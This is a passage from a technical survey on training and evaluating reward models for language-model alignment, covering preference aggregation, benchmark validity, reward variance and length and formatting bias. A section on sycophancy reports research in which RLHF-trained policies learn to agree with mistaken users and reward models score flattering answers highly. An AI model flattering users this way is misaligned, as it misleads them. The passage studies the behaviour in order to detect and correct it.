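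Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found that the general model, with lists of a fixed length, cannot represent some cycles together with another response that beats everything in the cycle. Their hybrid adds an ordinary score to the cyclic part, so a response with a high enough score can always win. On the harder RewardBench 2, the 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry and general models both scored 70.1%, and the hybrid scored 71.0%.

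The hybrid led to larger gains in policy training. With 2-billion-parameter preference models, the trained policy reached a 46.8% win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark using the hybrid, against 40.9% using Bradley-Terry, though Huang and colleagues also changed the training algorithm for the hybrid. Neither RewardBench test measures cycles, so the improvements may come from the models' extra flexibility. For a 9-billion-parameter reward model, the evidence gives little reason to replace Bradley-Terry in a baseline.

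### When the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) argue in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that many uses of a reward model don't need accurate gaps between scores or accurate choice probabilities. For example, best-of-N sampling picks the same response from any scores that put the candidates in the same order, so a reward model used for it can get the gaps wrong as long as it preserves the order.

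A simpler method splits each comparison into two separate examples, marks the winner 1 and the loser 0, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the mark from the prompt and response. The classifier estimates how likely a response is to be preferred over a typical alternative, regardless of which response it was actually compared with, and its log-odds serve as the score. The method also works with standard tools such as decision trees, which don't easily fit a difference between two scores.

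Sun and colleagues compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. A gold reward model supplied 5,000 to 40,000 labels with simulated errors, and they judged each method by the gold score of the best of 500 responses. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, which were ahead when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but their performance fell more as errors increased.

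The label error rate of about 16% estimated earlier is in the range where classifiers did better. But all the reward models in this experiment were small networks or decision trees trained on fixed features from a language model. The result may not carry over to a 9-billion-parameter reward model whose features change during training. Training a classifier takes little compute, so the team could train one on the same labels and compare the two.

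Training with a KL penalty requires the right gaps between scores as well as the right order. Suppose three responses are equally likely at the start and β is 1. With scores of 0, 1 and 2, the ideal policy writes the best response 67% of the time. With scores of 0, 1 and 4, it does so 94% of the time and moves much further from the starting policy, even though the order is the same.

Sun and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts. This gave better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt, mostly when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality. Such comparisons could also fix the arbitrary offsets between prompts. However, the gold model scored every response on one scale, so even a poem and a tax calculation could be compared. Human labellers may find it hard to make such comparisons consistently, and the experiment didn't test whether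 they can.

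## When labellers want different things

Suppose 60% of labellers prefer response A to response B and would gain 1 point from getting it, while the other 40% prefer B and would gain 5 points. If everyone picks their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry fit puts it ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. But the average gain is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points from A and 0.4 × 5 = 2 points from B, so B is better by 1.4 points.

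The fit goes wrong because labels don't record how strongly people feel, but noise in their choices can reveal some of this. If each labeller follows the Bradley-Terry formula, people in the first group pick A only 73% of the time, while people in the second pick B more than 99% of the time. B then wins 56% of the comparisons, and the fit correctly ranks B above A.

But noise doesn't always help. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a case in which 70% of people gain 1 point from a response and 30% lose M points. The fitted reward model favours that response however large M is, because the first group's noisy choices alone give it 51% of the votes. If M is 100, people lose 29.3 points on average.

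### Ranking by share of comparisons won

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a Bradley-Terry fit to pooled labels ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score.

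The result follows from the logistic loss. At its minimum, the predicted wins for each response a match its actual wins:

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a over b),

where both sums run over all the responses b. The left side rises with r(a), so a response that wins more often must have a higher score. This is why B outranked A in Xing's example.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the labeller is or which instructions they followed. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to favour answers that omit the grants, which saves most users a little time but does great harm to the few who need the aid.

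The Borda count and the average benefit rank responses in the same order if differences between people act like independent noise with the same distribution for every response. This assumption is plausible for small variations in wording, but less so for a response that one group needs and another finds irrelevant.

### Mixing helpfulness with harmlessness

In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, labellers judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each test pair contained one safe response and one harmful one.

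They also trained reward models that give each response a distribution of scores. One version predicts a mean m and a standard deviation s for each response, with

P(A over B) = Φ[(m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version, shown in the table, assigns probabilities to a set of evenly spaced scores. Its cautious score is the first percentile of the distribution, so a response scores well only if nearly all of its plausible scores are good.

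| Reward model | Training labels | Scores the harmful response higher | Picks the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score roughly halved the standard model's failures on jailbreaks but lowered helpfulness accuracy by 2 percentage points. The distributions also showed that the data was missing something. In the version with means and standard deviations, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the mixture.

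This remedy needs only a few extra outputs from the reward model's last layer. However, the researchers tested the reward models without training a policy on them. A wide distribution also doesn't show whether labellers disagreed because of taste, carelessness or conflicting instructions. A cautious score penalises any response that divides people, which makes sense for dangerous requests but would make jokes and stories blander. If the team knows which instructions applied to each label, it can train two reward models and choose the trade-off itself.

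### How the compared pairs change the ranking

The share of comparisons a response wins depends on which other responses it is compared with. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups and three responses.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
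| Value to the second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose response 3 makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison, and responses 1 and 2 split the rest equally. The fit then ranks response 2 first, as the average does. If response 3 makes up 4%, response 1 comes first, although the values haven't changed.

To see how often this could matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated how different groups valued the options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions, and the top choice for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from one set of options to another was enough to change the ranking. These counts depend on the choice model they used to turn survey answers into values.

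In an offline project, responses are compared with whatever the starting policy tends to write. If it mostly writes long answers, a response's score largely reflects how it compares with long answers. The team can test for this by refitting the reward model with different weights on the pairs and checking whether the ranking of important responses changes.

### What anonymous choices can't show

More data doesn't reveal the mix of preferences either, if the team has only anonymous choices between two responses. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves this with a population split evenly between people with opposite tastes. If one half chooses A over B 88% of the time, the other half does so 12% of the time, and the population as a whole chooses A 50% of the time. The same happens for every pair, so the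 data look exactly like data from people with no preferences.

Asking people to choose the best of three responses can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose half the population scores a short, a medium and a long answer at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half scores them at −2, 0 and 2. Preferences between any two answers still split evenly. But when people choose the best of all three, only 12% choose the medium answer, whereas a third of indifferent people would. A team that collects rankings and then splits them into separate pairs loses this information.

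Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem from econometrics which shows that one choice per person among three or more responses can determine the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem requires linear scores, sufficiently varied responses, and an unlimited number of people whose tastes are unrelated to the options they see. Choices between two responses would also work, but each person would have to make at least as many varied comparisons as the reward model has features.

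In the experiment, simulated people with three personality types, two of them exact opposites, each made one choice. An algorithm sorted the people into types while training a separate policy for each type with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. When people chose among three options instead of two, accuracy for the opposite types rose from 52% and 55% to 58% for both, while accuracy for the third type fell from 65% to 63%. Policies trained with the true types reached 71% to 77%, so the third option provided only a small part of the missing information about people's types.

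*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) points out that an even split among labellers could mean that each person is unsure, that two groups have firm and opposite preferences, or that nobody has a preference but the form required a choice. Anonymous choices can't distinguish these cases, but asking the same person the same question twice can separate lasting differences between people from momentary noise.

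When labellers split 60 to 40 on a pair, two different labellers disagree 48% of the time. If asked again, labellers would never contradict themselves if everyone had a firm favourite, but would do so 48% of the time if everyone were equally unsure. The gap between the rate at which labellers disagree with each other and the rate at which they contradict themselves therefore measures lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues also show that letting labellers abstain reveals how often they have no preference. They tested these results only on synthetic data, and the method assumes that people answer afresh the second time. If labellers remember their first answer, disagreement will look more lasting than it is.

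### Fairness conditions and worst cases

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, offers standards for judging a reward model fitted to pooled preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) reviews 2024 work by Luise Ge and colleagues on two of them. Pareto optimality requires the model to score A higher than B if everyone prefers A. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model's ranking to agree with the majority on every pair whenever a single ranking can do so.

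Ge and colleagues showed that Bradley-Terry fitting can violate both conditions when scores are weighted sums of fixed features. The same weights apply to every comparison, so the fitted scores can contradict even a unanimous preference if that improves the fit on other comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy later found that weighting the terms of the loss suitably can enforce both conditions.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average benefit a method can lose in the worst case. It defines distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the trained policy delivers. Suppose each person values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses A over B with probability σ(s × gap), where σ is the logistic function, the gap is A's value minus B's, and a larger s means more decisive choices. With s at 10, a gap of 0.1 raises the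 chance of choosing the better response from 50% to 73%. A gap ten times as large raises it to nearly 100%, only about twice the increase, so many weak preferences can outvote a few strong ones.

For large s, the worst-case distortion of RLHF is at least about s, even with no limit on KL divergence. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in s or without bound, depending on which pairs people compare. The Nash equilibrium approach of Munos and colleagues keeps distortion to about s/2, the best possible guarantee. These worst-case results don't show how much an ordinary chat project loses.

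Dong and colleagues studied how the features a reward model can use affect this problem by splitting the model's excess loss into two parts. One comes from treating different responses as the same and shrinks as the features become richer. The other comes from preferences that no single score can fit and tends to grow, because richer features expose more preference cycles. In tests on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, the total excess loss was often lowest with a moderate number of features.

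If richer features keep all the distinctions of the simpler ones, a model that uses them can reproduce the simpler model's scores, so the lowest possible loss can't rise. The increases in loss in the experiments therefore probably came from restrictions or errors in the fitting, and they aren't a good reason to choose a smaller reward model. The result does show that better features won't make conflicting preferences fit one score.

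### Changing the loss

The standard fit gives less weight to people with strong preferences. Aouad and colleagues show that when feature differences follow a normal distribution, each person's preferences are weighted in proportion to the average of p(1 − p), where p is their chance of picking the first response. That average is 0.25 for someone who chooses at random and about 0.01 for someone who picks their preferred response 99% of the time.

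Their sign estimator finds scores that match the labelled order on as many pairs as possible, ignoring the size of the gaps between scores. If individual values are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority on each pair prefers the response with the higher average, so the method ranks the responses correctly. The opening example isn't symmetric, so if everyone picks their favourite, the sign estimator also ranks A first.

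The researchers tested the method on 200 simulated people, with GPT-4o-mini imitating real survey respondents. With 200,000 labels on pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, disagreement with the average preference fell from about 12% to 8%. The method also did better than an algorithm that used labeller identities to sort people into groups. That algorithm improved on the standard fit with two groups but got worse with three or five, possibly because each group had less data.

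The sign estimator needs no extra information, but its guaranteed error shrinks more slowly, at a rate of n^(−1/3) instead of the usual n^(−1/2). Halving that error therefore takes eight times as many labels instead of four.

### Using identities and response times

Knowing which labels came from the same person allows a better correction. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of labels from the same person are enough to estimate how much score gaps vary across people. They add a term for that variance to the predicted choice probabilities. The correction is approximate, but it moved policies closer to the average preference in a small synthetic test.

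If every type of person labels every pair, the team can recover the average exactly using only the pairs on which they all agree. Suppose the five people from the opening example, three who gain 1 point from A and two who gain 5 from B, choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Among unanimous votes, the log-odds of A over B are 3 × 1 − 2 × 5 = −7, which is five times the average gap of −1.4. But all five agree only about 2% of the time, so the team would need around 260 labels for each unanimous vote. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no consistent loss for direct training can use the other votes.

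The researchers tested this method on Llama-3-8B with three simulated types of labeller, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model's agreement with the average preference rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. To create the training data, they resampled the three types' choices on each pair until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

Response times could provide similar information without identifying labellers. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard psychological model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the preference is strong. In the opening example, with noise set to match the Bradley-Terry formula, people with the 5-point preference decide in less than half the time the others take. The paper proves that choices and response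 times together can recover the average preference, even if each anonymous labeller makes only one choice.

The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a habitually careful person could appear to have weak preferences. The method worked on synthetic data and on a dataset of choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones. With text, reading time may also far exceed decision time, so the team shouldn't rely on response times until someone has tested the method on text.

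### Separate rewards for different people

A single score has to be a compromise between people's preferences, so some researchers prefer to personalise it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues for this and surveys the methods. A reward model can combine a shared part with a small part for each user, or the policy's prompt can include a description of the user's preferences. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% over non-personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalisation, and acknowledges risks such as filter bubbles and psychological manipulation. The proposal keeps the same safety limits for everyone.

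Data is the team's main obstacle. Dividing 20,000 comparisons among five groups leaves 4,000 for each, and labellers' preferences don't show what a new user wants. The team could still use separate reward models to train a single policy, by averaging their scores and relabelling the data with the result. Shirali and colleagues recommend this as a practical way to use all the labels, though it requires training and storing a model for each group.

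Chidambaram and colleagues instead combined the groups' policies to limit the largest loss for any group relative to its own best policy. On simulated survey respondents from four countries, the largest loss was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. Whether to protect the worst-off group or maximise the average is a value judgement.

### When majority rule is what the developer wants

A developer may have good reasons to keep the standard fit. Average benefit is only meaningful if one person's 5 points can be compared with another's 1, and a Bradley-Terry model infers larger differences in points for people who choose more consistently. A decisive labeller may therefore appear to care more than a hesitant one who has just as much at stake. The standard fit gives the two a more equal say because it counts their choices.

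Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If a minority feels strongly that a chatbot should repeat a conspiracy theory, the developer probably doesn't want strength of feeling to decide. For matters of taste, the Borda winner may be a reasonable compromise. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one group loves long summaries, another loves short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long or short summaries score highest when the groups' preferences are averaged, but the fitted reward model ranks medium ones narrowly first.

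The defence is weaker when a minority has a serious need, as with the Pell Grants, or when the labellers don't resemble the users. It also doesn't justify the fit being sensitive to which pairs people compare. Labellers can also sometimes manipulate the Borda count by misreporting their choices to get a result they prefer.

### What to record during collection

The team can choose a rule after buying labels, but it can't recover information it never collected. Most of the useful records are cheap to collect.

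| Record | What it makes possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An anonymous code for each labeller | Estimating how much people differ, or fitting separate rewards | Almost none |
| The instructions behind each label | Separate reward models for different aims | Almost none |
| How the team chose each pair | Refitting as if people had compared a different mixture | Almost none |
| Decision time and response length | Testing response-time methods later | Almost none |
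| Separate answers for "no preference" and "can't judge" | Telling indifference from a real split | Fewer decisive labels |
| Second judgements by the same labeller on 300 pairs, weeks later | Telling lasting disagreement from noise | 1.5% of the budget |
| The best of three responses on some prompts | Evidence about the mix of preferences | About half as much reading again |

The 300 pairs that the same person labels twice should also be the ones that a second person labels to measure agreement. If different people disagree on 27% of them and the same person's two labels differ on 10%, the 17-point gap would be accurate to within about 6 points. That is enough to show whether lasting differences between labellers are common, but not which pairs they affect.

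## Testing the reward model before using it

A reward model can rank most pairs correctly and still lead to a poor policy, so the team should run several tests before using it. Most of these tests need only computing time once people have labelled the 2,000 comparisons held back for testing.

### Accuracy on held-out comparisons

The basic test is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the response the labeller chose. At an accuracy of about 70%, 2,000 comparisons give a margin of error of 2 percentage points. If two reward models disagree on 15% of those comparisons, a difference in accuracy of less than 1.7 points could easily be chance.

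Because labels are noisy, the highest possible accuracy is well below 100%. It also helps to compare the reward model with a crude rule, such as always picking the longer answer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on three datasets. On the WebGPT comparisons, the reward model was right 61.5% of the time and the length rule 55.7%. The gap was wider for technical answers from Stack Exchange (70% against 59.6%) and for RLCD, a set of machine-labelled chats (80% against 63.1%).

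High accuracy doesn't show what the reward model has learned. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. A logistic regression on those features alone correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward model, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%.

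### Calibration

Calibration means that predicted probabilities match how often people make each choice. Bai and colleagues grouped test pairs by score gap and compared the accuracy in each group with the Bradley-Terry prediction. Calibration was slightly worse for reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels. If the team splits its 2,000 pairs into ten groups, each group's accuracy will have a margin of error of about 6 points.

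Shen and colleagues warn against testing the reward model with the probability it assigns to the labelled winner. That response wins by definition, so even a correct prediction of 70% would count as an error. The team should instead count how often labellers chose the response with the higher score.

Suppose that, for a group of pairs, the reward model gives its preferred response an 80% chance of being the one people chose, but it is right only 70% of the time. The score gap for these pairs is 1.39 and should be 0.85 to match the 70% accuracy, so the team could divide every score by 1.6. This leaves the accuracy unchanged but makes the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward.

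Shen and colleagues found that reversing more of the training labels reduced calibration error, probably by making the predictions less confident, so good calibration isn't evidence of good labels. The meaning of a score can also vary by prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) plotted the scores of 100 responses to each of ten prompts against their ranks, and the relationship differed between prompts. An extra point could therefore raise a response's rank by many places on one prompt and only a few on another.

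### Prompts and responses from elsewhere

Held-out pairs resemble the training pairs, so they can't show how the reward model handles unfamiliar text. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar responses, using a gold reward model as the ground truth. A reward model trained on responses from the public UltraFeedback dataset was right on 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy to be trained. Another, trained only on that policy's responses, was right on 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs.

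The team's test pairs come from its own starting policy, which is the right place to begin. The team could add 300 pairs on prompts from another source, and 300 in which one response is the highest-scoring of 16 under the reward model. Each set would measure accuracy to within about 5 percentage points.

The team can also check the reward model against public data. *CHARM* (2025) compared the win rates implied by reward-model scores with those expected from language models' Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena. The scores were too high for some models' responses. A correction based on a few language models also improved the match for two that the researchers had not used to make it.

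### How the standard benchmarks work

*RewardBench* (2024) contains 2,985 prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with a good response and a bad one. Random guessing scores 50%.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) designed *RM-Bench* to test whether reward models can judge substance separately from style. They used GPT-4o to write most of the correct and incorrect responses, so that a reward model couldn't succeed by recognising the stronger model's writing. Each response has a short version, a long plain version and a long version with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Hard" accuracy is measured on the three in which the incorrect response has the more elaborate style.

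*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark in two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users on responses from 20 language models. The second measures how well a reward model picks out correct responses. It has 2,555 prompts with answers that software can check, and 32 responses to each prompt from the same language model.

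*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. One of the six categories, Ties, uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, with a larger gap between the two groups than among the right answers.

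An 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model has the highest overall score that Malik and colleagues list, 84.1%. It scored 96.7% on safety, 77.6% on maths and 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. The published scores for the other two newer benchmarks date from October 2024, so current reward models probably do better. The best average on RM-Bench was 70.1%, and the best reward model on the human votes matched 66.6% of them.

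### Do the scores predict a better policy?

Several groups have tested whether reward models with higher benchmark scores produce better responses. Two of their benchmarks cover narrower uses. FC-RewardBench, introduced in *ToolRM* (2025), covers calls to software tools. CARE covers cultural knowledge, and *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared it with M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench.

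| Benchmark | Use of the reward models | Reward models tested | Correlation with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Training with PPO | 4 | 0.21 |
| RM-Bench | Training with PPO | 4 | 0.55 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | Training with DPO, judged by human votes | 9 | 0.77 |
| M-RewardBench | Reinforcement learning | 17 | Below 0.32 |
| CARE | Reinforcement learning | 17 | Above 0.77 |
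| FC-RewardBench | Best-of-32 | 11 | 0.84 |
| RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 |

Benchmarks predict best-of-N results well because both depend only on how the reward model orders a fixed set of responses. The results of policy training are harder to predict. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train policies against 17 reward models, and reward models scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 gave similarly good results. Policies did much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, even if the reward model scored near the top of the benchmark. The team avoids this problem by building its reward model from a copy of the starting policy.

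Frick and colleagues ran the most realistic test. They used nine reward models to choose training pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting policies. Accuracy on human preferences predicted those votes best, with a correlation of 0.77, while RewardBench scores correlated negatively with them. But with only nine reward models, the true value behind that 0.77 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many measures on the same nine results, which makes the best one look better than it is.

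Accuracy is particularly uninformative when the candidate reward models are about equally accurate. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write an explanation before choosing, most of which scored between 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3. Their accuracy had a correlation of 0.37 with policy quality, compared with 0.95 for a measure that also required a sound explanation. The team can't use the second measure on an ordinary reward model, which only outputs a number.

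### Right order, weak signal

Razin and colleagues explain why even perfect accuracy may not be enough. Policy training relies on differences between the scores of responses the policy generates, so it has little signal to learn from when those scores are nearly equal.

Suppose a policy writes a good answer A half the time, an ordinary answer B half the time, and gibberish C almost never. Two reward models use the same range of scores:

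| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 1 | 0.98 | −1 | 3 of 3 |
| Second reward model | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 |

If p is the probability of A, the push towards A is proportional to p(1 − p) times the gap in reward between A and B. That gap is 0.02 for the first reward model and 2 for the second, so raising A's probability to 90% takes 100 times as long with the first. With a KL penalty and β at 0.1, the ideal policy under the first reward model writes A only 55% of the time, however long training lasts. Best-of-N sampling with the same reward model would still choose A.

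The relevant quantity is reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

This holds for both the true and the learned reward. The variance of the reward also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one policy may give another policy's responses nearly equal rewards.

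In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against five ordinary reward models, the gold model, and a version of the gold model that ranked responses the same way but with smaller gaps between scores. They first put all the scores on a common scale. The compressed version had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, and it improved the true reward much more slowly than ordinary reward models with variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Across the experiment, the gain in true reward during the first pass through the data correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial compressed model, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

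High variance does not help if the reward model's scores are wrong. In a second experiment, the reward model with the highest variance scored only 65.4 on RewardBench. It produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the true reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each ranking error by how much it would harm policy training. This weighted accuracy usually predicted policy quality better than ordinary accuracy, though the correlation was sometimes weak.

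The team can measure the variance of the reward model's scores without buying labels, by scoring ten responses from its starting policy to each of a few hundred prompts. It should then check how the high-scoring responses differ from the low-scoring ones, since the difference may be length.

### Length

Singhal and colleagues generated eight responses to each prompt and found that the correlation between length and reward model score was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for RLCD. During PPO training, the average WebGPT answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, 2% of the reward gain remained for WebGPT, 53% for Stack Exchange and 27% for RLCD.

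Researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting WebGPT policy to the starting policy 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the real reward model. Any bias the judges have towards long answers can't fully explain this result, because the longest of eight answers from the starting policy won only 48% of the time, although these answers were even longer.

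The reward model's length bias comes from both the labels and the fit. Labellers chose the longer WebGPT answer only slightly more than half the time, but the fitted model's rewards correlated strongly with length. The model learned little from most training pairs, and its confident predictions mostly followed length, even when they were wrong. Length may sometimes reflect useful detail, but it is a poor guide to correctness. In Frick and colleagues' test on pairs with one correct answer, a baseline that scored answers only by verbosity was right 46% of the time.

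Newer reward models are still biased toward longer responses. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.37 for three 8-billion-parameter reward models on RewardBench 2. Using a larger reward model may help. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to lengthen responses, while training against a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

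### Formatting

RM-Bench measures how much style affects a reward model's accuracy. The model with the highest average was right 74.7% of the time when both responses had the same style, but 46.6% when the incorrect response had the more elaborate style. On hard maths comparisons, it was right 28.4% of the time.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found strong preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis in human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models, so a reward model's formatting bias comes partly from its labels. Reward models also pick up this bias very easily, since the researchers could create a strong one by biasing less than 1% of the training data. For the team, that would be fewer than 200 comparisons.

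### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Sharma and colleagues found in a regression that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response people chose, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful responses.

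The researchers then tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It gave a higher score to a persuasive response that agreed with the user than to a brief correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response still scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because each agreeing response was the highest-scoring of 4,096 under a similar reward model. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also chose the agreeing responses more often on harder misconceptions.

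*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The chosen responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. The labels therefore encourage agreement in some parts of the data but do not consistently favor flattery.

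*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows how optimisation enlarges a small bias that usually comes from the labels. Training makes a policy more agreeable if its agreeing responses score higher on average than its other responses. Suppose the starting policy agrees with a mistaken user 30% of the time, those responses score 0.5 points higher, and scores don't otherwise vary. The ideal policy then agrees 41% of the time with β at 1, and 98% of the time with β at 0.1. The researchers found that such reward gaps were common, and agreement shifted in every setup they tested.

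### A test that changes one feature

Long responses often contain more information, so a correlation between length and score doesn't prove the reward model is making a mistake. A paired test holds the content fixed. In one RM-Bench example, a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a clause to the end of the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

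To test for formatting bias, the team could have a language model rewrite 200 responses as bulleted lists without changing the content, then turn the lists back into prose. Comparing the reward model's scores for the two rewrites, instead of for a rewrite and the original, cancels out any general effect of rewriting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) provides prompts for both steps for features such as jargon and vagueness. A person should check a sample to make sure the content hasn't changed.

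If the list versions score 0.85 points higher on average, the reward model predicts that people will choose them about 70% of the time. The team can show the same 200 pairs to labellers. If the labellers choose the lists about half the time, the bias comes from how the reward model was fitted. If they choose the lists about 70% of the time, the bias comes from the labels.

The test for agreement with the user has to change the prompt, and scores for different prompts aren't comparable. The team should therefore score the same correct answer and the same wrong answer under both prompts, then compare the correct answer's lead in each. If it leads by 1 point when the user states no view and by 0.2 when the user favours the wrong answer, agreement is worth 0.8 points.

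### How well corrections work

Singhal and colleagues tried three changes to the training data. Balancing removed pairs until the preferred response was as likely to be shorter as longer. Random pairing added examples in which the rejected response to a prompt was labeled as preferred over a response to a different prompt. The third change kept only pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence. Each cell in the table shows accuracy, then the correlation between length and score.

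| Training data | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Random pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

Random pairing was the only change that reduced the correlation without lowering accuracy, and it needs no new labels. The effect on policies was inconsistent. Simulated judges preferred the random-pairing policy to the standard one 58% of the time on Stack Exchange, 49% on WebGPT and 44% on RLCD. They preferred the balancing policy 57% of the time on Stack Exchange, with much shorter answers, but only 44% on RLCD. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward during PPO stopped the policy from learning at all on two of the three datasets.

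Other methods change the reward model itself. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes ODIN, which trains one output for quality and another for length, then discards the length output before policy training. Averaging several reward models also helps, but the models often share errors, which averaging does not remove.

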